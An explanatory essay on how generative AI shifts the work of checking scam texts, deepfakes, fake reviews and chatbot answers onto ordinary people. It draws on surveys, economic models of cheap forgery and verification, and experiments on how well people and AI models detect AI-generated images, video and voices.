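# The work of checking that AI systems push onto ordinary people

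## What a verification burden is and how it reaches people

A verification burden is the time, money, attention and worry it takes a person to find out whether something is genuine or correct. People have long had to check goods and rumors. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, adds to this burden by making convincing messages, pictures, voices, reviews and answers cheap to produce. Much of the work of checking them falls on the people who receive them.

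Suppose a woman has ordered a pair of boots online. She gets a text with a link, saying the post office is holding her parcel until she pays a small fee. Military Consumer, a US government consumer-advice site, recommends not clicking the link and instead looking up the tracking information on the shop's own site or in her account there. *Smishing*, a U.S. Postal Inspection Service page on text message scams, also recommends checking whether she signed up for tracking texts about this parcel and whether the text came from one of the five-digit numbers the Postal Service uses. So she finds the order email, logs in to the shop's site and compares what she finds with the text.

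At lunch a woman's brother forwards her a video in which the mayor tells residents to stop drinking the tap water. To check it, she would have to find out who posted it first, look for the announcement on the city's website or in the local news, and perhaps search the web for a still from the clip. In the afternoon she shops for a space heater, and the best-rated one has four thousand reviews. She can read the one-star reviews, see whether the praise all arrived in the same week, open a few reviewers' profiles and look up the seller somewhere else. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot gives a clear, confident answer, with a small notice underneath that AI can make mistakes. To check the answer, she would have to read the sources, if there are any, to see whether they support it, or find a pharmacist who is still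 at work.

### The burden and the harm of being deceived

People can carry a verification burden for years without ever being fooled. If everything she met that day was genuine, then the postage really was short, the mayor really did speak, the reviewers had bought the heater and the chatbot was right about the tablets. In that case she lost no money and believed nothing false, but she still spent a good part of her day on checks, or skipped them and went to bed slightly uneasy about the tablets.

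Surveys suggest that far more people have to watch for scams than lose money to them. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,173 US adults. About 41% said that they receive scam attempts every day, while 6% said that a scammer had personally deceived them out of money during 2025. The daily figure was 58% in AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll by a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which counted online advertisements as well as messages and calls. These daily figures are based on people's suspicions, so they may include clumsy but honest messages from banks, and they leave out scams that nobody noticed. Both polls give a sense of the load on people, but they cover scams of every kind, with or without AI, and don't measure how much of that load AI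 has added.

Checking for scams involves a lot of small, dull work. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes Porschel Smith, a 22-year-old who gets several scam calls a day and even more scam emails. She recognises some at once because the callers mention programmes she knows do not exist. Others come from the hacked accounts of people she knows, and she has to question the sender for a while before she can tell that the message is a scam.

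People can also check and still be harmed. One victim Gallup interviewed, a woman in her twenties, applied for a freelance job only after looking at the company's website, its LinkedIn page and its employees' profiles. Everything looked legitimate enough, but the job was a scam. Victim counts therefore leave out most of the burden, and we can't infer much about people's safety from how often they check.

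Checking is directed at a particular item, such as a text or a video. Vigilance is staying alert for deception that may or may not come, and it has no obvious stopping point. A person can be vigilant all day without checking anything, or check a chatbot's arithmetic without suspecting anyone of deceit. According to Gallup, most Americans worry continually about scams, and they are more concerned about falling victim to one than about car theft or a break-in at home.

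### Three routes

If the text, the video and the reviews were fake, they would all burden the woman in the same way, because a third party would be using AI to deceive her. The deceiver hides, and she could not in practice enforce any duty they owe her. The fake video would be a deepfake, which is synthetic media (images, video or audio that AI generated or substantially altered) that passes for a real person or event. Since she cannot tell in advance which items are fake, she has to check the genuine ones too.

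The chatbot's answer reaches her by another route. A company she knows by name openly supplies AI output and tells her to check it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) analyzes the contracts that people accept when they use generative AI services. It finds that these contracts make the user alone responsible and liable for outputs, although an output depends on both the user's request and a model that only the company controls. A user who gets bad output can change the request and hope for a better result.

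Many people say they check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked them an open question about whether, why and how they check. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, often by comparing the output with a search engine or another website. Some saw no point in checking. One respondent wrote that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI", and asked for a quick and easy way to do it. In another survey, *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they check AI output against outside sources.

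People reported these habits themselves, and questions about one specific habit give lower numbers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54% of people across six countries had seen an AI-generated answer to a web search in the past week. Only a third said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Many of these people were just searching the web, not looking for a chatbot, when they got an answer that someone ought to check.

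People also carry a verification burden when they must prove that they, or their work, are genuine. A student whose teacher suspects a chatbot of writing her essay may have to produce her drafts. A man who calls his mother from a borrowed phone may have to answer a question that only her son could answer. These cases stretch the definition a little, because the student and the son already know the truth and spend their time helping someone else find it out.

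### Why trust is the normal state

All this would matter less if people went through life checking everything anyway. They do not, and two bodies of work explain why.

The communication scholar Timothy Levine argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) that people believe what others tell them unless some trigger brings the possibility of deception to mind, and that suspicion takes mental effort. He calls this account truth-default theory. His favourite example is that psychologists often plant assistants who pose as fellow participants in experiments, and the real participants almost never suspect them. Levine regards the default as useful, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time. It also means that a liar who sets off no trigger usually succeeds.

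*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for judging sources and claims, because without such protection listeners would be worse off for communicating. Speakers want to produce an effect in their audience, and a false statement sometimes does that better than a true one. The paper compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to collide with us but still follow their movements, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and ordinary trust depends on it.

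The two accounts differ over what happens before suspicion arises. Sperber and colleagues, writing before Levine had published his theory, objected to earlier versions of default trust. They argued that if people examine a claim only when circumstances call for it, they must already be somewhat vigilant to recognise those circumstances. They also doubted the experiments behind the idea. In one well-known study, participants tended to remember false statements as true if something distracted them at the wrong moment, but the statements were about the meaning of Hopi words, which the participants had no reason to care about. When later researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as ones about whether Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

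Both accounts hold that deliberate scrutiny is occasional and takes effort, and that most of the time people get by on something much easier. This agreement matters more for the verification burden than their disagreement does. Vigilance weighs on people when it is high enough to notice, as when a street is so full of pickpockets that nobody enjoys the walk. Levine expects suspicion to be worth the effort where deception is common or does serious damage. Even there, suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and in the experiments the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honest people bear the consequences of being disbelieved, which is one reason everyone else is asked for more proof when third parties deceive more.

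These theories don't fit chatbots well. Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty a bigger problem than incompetence in human informants, who are wrong no more often than we are. With a chatbot's answer about tablets, the worry is mostly whether it is correct, and asking who gains from a lie does not help much. The triggers for checking are also unreliable. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said that they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know. The researchers point out that nothing prompts such a check if the errors are hard to spot.

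### Who else could do the checking

In each of these cases, someone other than the recipient could do at least part of the checking. The table uses the cases from the woman's day and adds a pharmacy chain that offers the chatbot to its customers.

| Party | Role in the example | Checking it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops the chatbot and puts it on the market | Test answers about medicines before release |
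| Deployer | The pharmacy chain that runs the chatbot for its customers | Have a pharmacist review common answers |
| Platform | Carries the video or the product reviews | Look into accounts and remove fakes |
| Bank or phone company | Carries the payment or the text | Query an odd payment, filter scam texts |
| Public body | Postal inspectors, a consumer regulator | Investigate senders, act on reports |

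The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines providers and deployers separately in *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. One firm can be both. The definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the pharmacy chain is a deployer but the woman asking about her tablets at home is not.

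Majorities of Americans put heavy responsibility for blocking online scams on the people who receive them and also on the institutions that could stop them earlier. In the AP-NORC poll, 65% gave banks and credit card companies a great deal or quite a lot of responsibility. The share was 58% for social media companies, 57% for individuals and 54% for the federal government. The margin of error is four points, so the last three are practically level.

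How much checking AI output needs is a separate question from who has to do it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) makes this distinction for students, using the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner must supply to tell usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The amount of checking depends on how much the output varies in quality, and who has to do it depends on where responsibility is placed. An AI-generated study guide is a heavy burden on students if the university releases it unchecked, but a light one if a tutor has checked it first.

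Researchers tried the second arrangement in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, a lecturer used an AI tool to turn the course documents into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A named teaching assistant checked every item against the source material and corrected or regenerated the weak ones before students saw them. The other half of the course had no comparable materials, and neither half had them the year before. Relative to that baseline, the share of exam marks below 60%, a threshold that many British employers use, fell by 24.7 percentage points. The gains were concentrated among the weakest students.

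The gains may not have come from moving the checks. Extra study material might have helped weaker students even without a tutor's approval, and the study's design cannot separate the effect of the material from the effect of the approval. Students may also have shifted revision time towards the half of the course with the new material. The case does show that the checking can be moved from students to an assistant, who did it once for a class of 85.

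Leaving the checking to recipients also affects people unequally. Dang and Nguyen call the burden regressive, because checking draws on knowledge, time and confidence, and the students who most need help have the least of all three. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who check legal advice from AI, similarly argues that the task of judging the advice falls on people without legal training, "the party least equipped to carry it". In *Alignment Debt*, users with poor internet connections cross-checked slightly less than others, probably because looking things up needs the same connection, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

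### Losing power without being overruled

The woman could pay the postage or ignore it, drink the water or not, and buy whichever heater she liked. Can people lose power when nobody overrides their choices?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a future in which verification tools exist but cost more than most people can or will pay. People give up trying to find out what is true because the effort looks futile. In this scenario, newsrooms, platforms and research institutions have each made individually sensible decisions that together have weakened people's ability to form accurate shared beliefs. Grey and Segerie count this as a path to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence without any single decisive event. They do not measure how far it has progressed.

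There is a reasonable case that having to check things does not take power away from people. They have long read contracts, counted their change and asked around about a builder, and few would say that this gives builders power over them. The woman can also decide for herself that a heater is not worth an hour of research. But with the tablets she may have no good option, because she must either trust an answer she cannot assess or do without it. Whether that is a loss of power or just a nuisance depends partly on what one thinks freedom requires, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how much checking people face and how well they can do it.

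## Why cheap generation creates more checking

How much checking people have to do depends partly on how much effort it takes to make something that could deceive them. Thieves have long been able to send a thousand people the same clumsy text about a parcel. But to mention the boots a particular woman had ordered, the shop and the delivery date, a thief had to research her, and most people were not worth the trouble. Generative AI has greatly reduced that effort, while checking a message still takes the woman about as long as it did before.

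### What a forgery costs and what a check costs

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) gives figures for how much cheaper AI makes spear phishing, in which a sender tailors a fake message to one person to make them click a link or hand over a password. When the researchers did this by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person, roughly 23 to gather information and the rest to write the email. Their AI tool did both jobs for about four cents an email. At the average US wage, which the paper puts at $34.55 an hour, the manual work costs nearly $20 per email.

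The cheap emails also worked well. The researchers emailed 101 recruits, and 54% of those who got a fully automated email clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 12% for a generic control email. Each group had only about 25 people, so the match between AI and experts is rough. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that an AI model can tailor a message using 10 to 15 posts from a public Instagram account. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), making a convincing fake video required a studio's budget in 2022 but only a consumer laptop by 2024.

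These costs affect who is worth deceiving. In the spear phishing experiment, the researchers assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they took from ordinary marketing. An expert's email would then earn about $1.73 on average, but the half hour of work it takes costs $2.74 even at the average Russian wage, so the expert loses money on average. The AI email earns about the same but costs five cents and takes a minute of someone's time. The researchers left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so they probably overestimated the profits. They also estimated that building the tool would cost about $16,000, which a scammer would recover after targeting roughly 10,000 people. Because the tool is profitable only at that scale, its owner has a reason to email people who wouldn't have been worth half an hour of an expert's time.

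*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that a low price does not make every message convincing. But at four cents each, a sender can afford to send many messages that fail, and the recipients have to deal with those too.

Checking still mostly takes a person's time, so it has not become easier as quickly as generation has become cheaper. Someone who gets a message about an order still has to look up the order. Many checks also need a source outside the message, such as a tracking page or a pharmacist, and people still have to queue for the pharmacist. A sender can email tailored messages to a thousand people for $40, or four cents each. If every recipient spends two minutes checking, that takes about 33 hours in total, and each has to do the whole check unless someone shares the result.

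Some checks may even take longer than before. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which checking takes more effort, or helps less reliably, as AI content becomes more common and less accurate. In the model, one person's checking also benefits the people around her, so if she weighs only her own effort and benefit, she will check less than would be best for everyone. The model's assumptions seem reasonable, but nobody has yet measured them in ordinary life.

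### Accept, ignore or check

Suppose the woman gets a text that may not be genuine. She can act on it, ignore it or check it. Each option has an expected loss, which is what she would lose per message, on average, if she treated many such messages the same way.

Let p be the base rate, the share of such messages that are fake. L is her loss if a fake fools her, B is the value of a genuine message to her, and c is the time and effort a check takes her. The check catches a share h of the fakes (the hit rate) and wrongly rejects a share f of the genuine messages (the false alarm rate).

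- Accepting everything costs pL, because every fake succeeds.
- Ignoring everything costs (1 − p)B, because she loses every genuine message.
- Checking everything costs c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB. She pays for the check, for the fakes that slip through and for the genuine messages she throws out by mistake.

The table uses L = $500, B = $10, c = $1 and f = 0.1. These numbers and the hit rates are invented for illustration. In real tests, hit rates vary with the kind of item people judge.

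| Share of fakes (p) | Hit rate (h) | Accept | Ignore | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | $2.50 | $9.95 | $3.00 | Accept |
| 1% | 0.6 | $5.00 | $9.90 | $3.99 | Check |
| 3% | 0.6 | $15.00 | $9.70 | $7.97 | Check |
| 3% | 0.3 | $15.00 | $9.70 | $12.47 | Ignore |

With a hit rate of 0.6, checking is her best option only while the share of fakes is between about 0.7% and 3.8%. She does better to ignore everything when the share is higher, and to trust everything when it is lower, which fits Levine's view that trust is a sensible default among mostly honest people. If better fakes cut the hit rate to 0.3, the range shrinks to between about 1.3% and 2.2%. So as fakes become more common, people first have reason to check more and later have reason to stop checking and ignore everything.

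In the last row of the table, the woman ignores every message. Out of every hundred, she throws away 97 genuine ones, worth $970 to her, and scammers get nothing. A shop trying to tell her about a real delivery problem also loses, but the formula leaves that out. Even at a base rate of 1%, where she checks, only $2.00 of her $3.99 loss comes from fakes that fool her. The rest comes from the time she spends checking and the genuine messages she rejects.

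In practice, people don't know p or h, they check some messages and not others, and they worry, which the formula leaves out. Some genuine messages, such as a bank's warning about a stolen card, are worth far more than $10, and ignoring them is expensive. Still, weighing the cost of a precaution against the loss it prevents is useful, and the security researcher Cormac Herley has done it for the security advice that computer users get.

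Judging by the phishing figures, AI can raise c and lower h. Its effect on p is less clear because honest senders can use AI too, and if genuine messages multiply as fast as fakes, p does not change. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) gives one reason to expect p to rise. In its model, AI makes up a larger share of the cost of low-quality content than of high-quality content, so cheaper AI favours low-quality content. Not all low-quality content is fake, but fakes that only have to pass a quick glance are probably low-quality.

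### When effort stops being a sign

People also save themselves a lot of checking by noticing how much effort someone has made. A long letter of condolence, full of memories of the person who died, suggests that the writer cared, because an indifferent person would not have bothered. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence set out the general idea that a signal is informative when people who have the quality it is meant to show can send it with less effort or expense than people who lack it. If everyone can send it with no effort or expense, the recipient learns nothing from it.

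Recipients of the AI emails in the spear phishing experiment seem to have relied on a signal of this kind. About 40% said the personal details made them trust the email more. A few years earlier, that would have been a fairly sensible inference, since a stranger would rarely have gone to the trouble of including them.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to one such signal in a labour market. They used records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to score proposals, partly on how well they fitted the job, for instance whether the writer had clearly read the post and understood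 the task. For most applications, they also knew how long the freelancer took to apply after opening the post. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

In those days, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between proposals, helped a freelancer's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and those who did so and got the job were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

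In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower. By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in score was worth only $14.85, and a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well.

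Employers also had more to read. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 of them, up from 12, so they read more applications but a smaller share of the total. AI may not explain all of this, because the market could have changed in other ways over the same years.

To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it with no written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers came out about even because they also paid lower wages, but freelancers' total gains fell by 4%. This is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. The loss can occur even if nobody lies, because employers can no longer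 tell an able freelancer's careful proposal from the rest. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers may turn to short trial jobs instead, which would take both sides much longer than reading a paragraph.

### Checking as the scarce input

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, uses the term "epistemic tax" for the friction and expense this adds to establishing what happened, who said what and which sources to trust. One of Ferrara's examples is the expense receipt. AI can now produce a convincing fake, complete with logo and signs of wear, so companies can no longer rely on a quick look. As they become more suspicious of all receipts, employees have to do more to prove that real ones are genuine.

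Ferrara also expects societies to drift towards believing convincing fakes or believing nothing at all, which resemble the woman's options of accepting everything and ignoring everything, on a much larger scale. Ferrara proposes ways to measure the tax, including the resources people need to authenticate claims, but does not estimate its size. The idea is plausible, and the examples show that some people already do extra checking, but not whether the tax is large.

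A more exact argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) They model an economy in which AI does more and more tasks, and argue that human time for verification then limits how much of the output is any use. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

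w × t / S

where w is the verifier's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth to come out and S is the verifier's experience. Computing power does not appear in this formula. Experience makes checking faster, but experienced people also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, expert checking becomes more expensive.

The t in the formula explains a lot about chatbots. If a chatbot gives the woman the wrong opening hours for a shop, she finds out when she gets there, but if it is wrong about her tablets, she may not find out for months, or may never connect her symptoms with the answer.

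As the gap between the two costs grows, AI can cheaply do more tasks that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for many of these tasks anyway, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on uninvolved people without compensating them.

The theory is mainly about firms that use AI agents, so it needs some adjusting for people who only receive AI output. It also does not measure how fast the gap is growing. Catalini and colleagues observe that AI first caught on for things people can verify in seconds, such as chat and images. Checking is that quick for someone who asks for a picture of the mayor at a press conference and can see at once whether it looks right, but someone who receives the picture has to find out whether the press conference took place.

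### Whether AI can take over the checking

If AI makes forgery easier, it might make checking easier too, and there is decent evidence that it does for scam emails. In the spear phishing experiment, the researchers also had AI models rate how suspicious 381 emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the better of two models, caught 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 genuine emails, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. The model also caught only 81% of the everyday phishing emails that the researchers had taken from online databases.

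Automated checking would still help even with these worse figures. If 3% of messages are fake, and assuming a price of one cent per check, automated checking with a hit rate of 0.81 and a false alarm rate of 0.15 would cost the woman about $4.30 a message. Checking for herself, with a hit rate of 0.6, cost her $7.97.

How much an automated checker helps depends on who runs it. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) compares small models on local hardware with commercial ones that charge by use. The hardware pays for itself only after roughly 160,000 to 900,000 website checks, and the small models are still less accurate than the large commercial ones. A phone company or email service could reach that number quickly, but a household would not. A person can paste messages into a commercial chatbot one at a time, but deciding which ones look doubtful enough to paste is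 already part of the work of checking.

Automated checking helps less when the evidence lies outside the item being checked. A model can detect an odd sender address in an email, but if a fake video is good enough, it cannot tell from the video alone whether the mayor really spoke. Catalini and colleagues also warn that a model checking another model's work may share its blind spots. If both make the same mistake about a blood pressure tablet, the second will approve the first one's answer, and the woman who asked will be more confident than she should be. Checking is easier in fields like mathematics, where people can confirm a proof without retracing how the AI found it.

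Making checking easier can leave people knowing less. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a sender who decides how much to reveal publicly and receivers who decide whether finding out more is worth the effort. For some values in the model, when checking becomes easier, the sender does best to reveal nothing useful. The receivers then check more often but learn less overall, because their extra checks do not make up for what the sender used to tell them. Since the result depends on those values, it is a warning about what could happen, not a reason to keep checking difficult.

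### Whether demand is the real limit

Some people accept that falsehoods have become easy to produce but doubt that this changes much, because people take in only as many as they want. A man who already has all the made-up stories he wants about a politician he dislikes has little use for a thousand more.

The elections of 2024 fit this view fairly well. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* likewise found that AI-generated content appeared only sporadically, even when people badly wanted reliable information and had little of it, and that recycled and miscaptioned images and videos filled the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also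 cites research from 2017, before the current tools, which found that fabricated news mostly reached people who were already persuaded and had little measurable effect.

This is good evidence against the idea that easily made fakes decided those elections, but people have to check what they see even when no fake persuades them. Scam texts reach the woman whether or not she wants them, and the employers on Freelancer.com did not ask for twice as many applications. Many people do want answers from chatbots, but they get errors along with them. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to look up information about elections, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

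The doubters are right, however, that exaggerating the number of fakes does harm. Suppose that only 0.5% of the woman's messages are fake, but warnings have convinced her that 3% are and that she would catch fewer than a third of the fakes. She will then ignore every message. This costs her $9.95 per message, while trusting them all would cost $2.50 per message.

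## Judging photos, videos and voices

Most people who receive a forwarded video first look at it and judge whether it seems real. Dozens of experiments have measured how well that works by showing people a mix of genuine and AI-generated items and asking them which is which. With recent generators, people usually get between 50%, the same as guessing, and about 85% right.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

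Suppose four people each watch 100 clips, half of them fake. The first judges every clip real, the second judges every clip fake, the third tosses a coin, and the fourth correctly judges 70% of the real clips and 70% of the fake ones.

| Viewer | Fakes caught (of 50) | Real clips rejected (of 50) | Accuracy | Accuracy if only 5 in 100 clips are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
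| Suspects everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Has some skill | 35 | 15 | 70% | 70% |

The first three viewers all score 50%, but they would behave very differently. The suspicious viewer would keep drinking the tap water after a real warning from the mayor, while the viewer who believes everything would buy bottled water after a fake one. When fakes are rare, as in the last column, the skilled viewer gets fewer clips right than the believer, because nearly all the clips are real and she still rejects 30% of the real ones.

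Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for this kind of task, splits performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells real items from fake ones. Bias, written c, is how far she leans towards one answer whatever she is looking at. Both come from the hit rate and the false alarm rate used in the example of the parcel texts, here written H and F:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
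- c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70% and about −0.52 for 30%, so the skilled viewer has a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of 0. For shares of exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust those scores slightly. Someone only guessing has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a viewer leans towards "real", and a negative c means she leans towards "fake".

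In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers correctly called deepfake videos fake 282 times out of 390 and wrongly called real videos fake 82 times out of 390. Their accuracy was 76%, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a slight bias towards answering "real", which is a good result for this kind of research. But if 3% of the clips they saw in daily life were fake, then at the same error rates they would call about 226 of every 1,000 clips fake, and about 204 of those would be real. They also felt just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they judged the deepfakes less accurately.

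### How well people do

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) describes one of the harder tests, an online game in which 165 players had to distinguish photographs of men and women from images made with Midjourney v7, a popular image generator. They got 54% right, and playing again barely helped. Pavão had generated several versions of each image and kept the most realistic one, much as someone posting a fake would. Players took about seven seconds per image on average. Quick answers were little better than guesses, and accuracy rose with viewing time, though perhaps partly because careful people are better at the task.

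*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people could spot AI-generated text, images or voices. Seventeen reported that people could not reliably beat chance. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but the extremes came from 20 language instructors judging translations and two poetry critics judging poems. Many of the other studies were also small, some with fewer than ten judges, and studies that small can easily miss a modest ability to spot AI. The review is therefore good evidence that people are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they are only guessing.

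People did best with voices. Listeners scored above chance in all three voice studies in the review, and in one, 36 Korean listeners got 75% right. Another found that under certain conditions listeners could not tell AI voices from recordings of people. Recognising that a voice is synthetic is also different from knowing whose voice it is. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, cite an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, the mistake that a caller posing as a relative relies on.

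The largest recent video test is in *Sure Enough to Share?* by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025, 973 US adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as cooking or wildlife. Half the clips came from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People correctly judged 62.5% of clips as real or AI-generated, with a d′ (sensitivity) of 0.66 and almost no bias toward either answer.

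Before they started, the participants predicted their own scores. On average they were almost exactly right, but the weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. So the people with the most reason to look for other evidence were the least likely to know it. People who were too sure of their answers were also more willing to share clips they thought were real, although the experiment can't show that their certainty caused the sharing.

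These figures make checking by eye look less worthwhile than in the parcel-text example. People in the video experiment caught about the same share of fakes as the woman in that example, but they rejected 36.5% of the real clips, while she rejected 10% of the real texts. With their error rates and the same invented costs, checking is the best option only when about 1.5% to 2.7% of items are fake, a narrower range than her 0.7% to 3.8%.

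### Portraits, age and AI models

People scored much higher, 85.2% on average, in an experiment on portraits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 volunteers between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged 20 faces, half of them real photographs and half made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3.

Older people did worse, especially on phones, where accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, compared with about 0.2 points on computers. People who rated themselves as good at spotting AI tended to score higher, and lower confidence statistically accounted for part of the decline with age. This doesn't necessarily contradict the video experiment, because confident people can be better than average and still overrate themselves. Xue and colleagues found both among people who said they knew a lot about AI.

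In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later gave 198 of the same portraits to 19 models that can read both images and text. In June 2026 the best models scored about 87%, level with adults in their twenties and thirties. About four weeks later a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 92.8%. Adults in their twenties had averaged 88.5% and those in their sixties 65.9%.

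Another new model, claude-fable-5, identified every AI portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. It was the best in the comparison at telling AI portraits from real ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.4 against about 2.3 for adults in their twenties, but it was strongly biased towards answering "fake". The human volunteers showed no bias in either direction at any age.

This tendency would matter a lot in everyday use. Among 1,000 portraits of which 30 are fake, gpt-5.6-sol would flag about 41, and 26 of those would be fake. Claude-fable-5 would flag 250, including all 30 fakes, so somebody would have to deal with 220 false alarms. A platform that used such a model to label pictures could give its users more to check.

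The models' answers were also less stable than their scores suggest. Each model saw four labelled examples before the test, and when the researchers repeated the test with different examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. The test covered only portraits, from two generators as they were in July 2025. Within those limits, the newest models are better than the average adult at this task, and a bank or a phone company could use one to help people who find it hard because of poor eyesight or inexperience.

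### Why scores range so widely

*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) noted that in earlier experiments with deepfake videos, people correctly labelled between 23% and 87% of the fakes. Several differences between the experiments help explain this range.

The choice of fakes probably matters most. Pavão kept only the most convincing images. Kim and Kim had each generator describe a real portrait and then recreate it from the description. They also gave people four practice rounds with feedback. More than three quarters of their volunteers were in their twenties or thirties. If each age group had counted equally, the average would have been about 79%.

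How well people spot a fake also depends on which system generated it, and newer systems do not always make more convincing fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. When people judged one face at a time, they were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2 (2020) and nearly 89% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024). The Stable Diffusion faces often looked too smooth and flawless, while StyleGAN2 left small errors around the ears and earrings that few people notice without help.

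In an experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, 87 viewers recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI, though this suspicion seems to have been specific to scenery. Overall, they were right about 64% of the real clips and about 57% of the AI ones, which doesn't really support the researchers' claim of a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic.

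Scores also depend on whether people know there is something to look for. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), viewers who weren't told to watch for deepfakes got 51% right, while forewarned viewers in another study got 66%. The comparison is rough because the experiments were different. A small study in Ramos's review compared the two conditions directly. Of 21 women who chatted with either a person or an AI, those who knew their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and the others 52%.

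For *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched each clip twice, knowing that some clips were fake. Their eyes mostly went to whatever stood out in the scene during the first viewing, but moved away from those places during the second. The researchers interpret this shift as a search for anomalies. People rarely watch their social media feeds that way, so they probably spot fakes less well there than in the laboratory.

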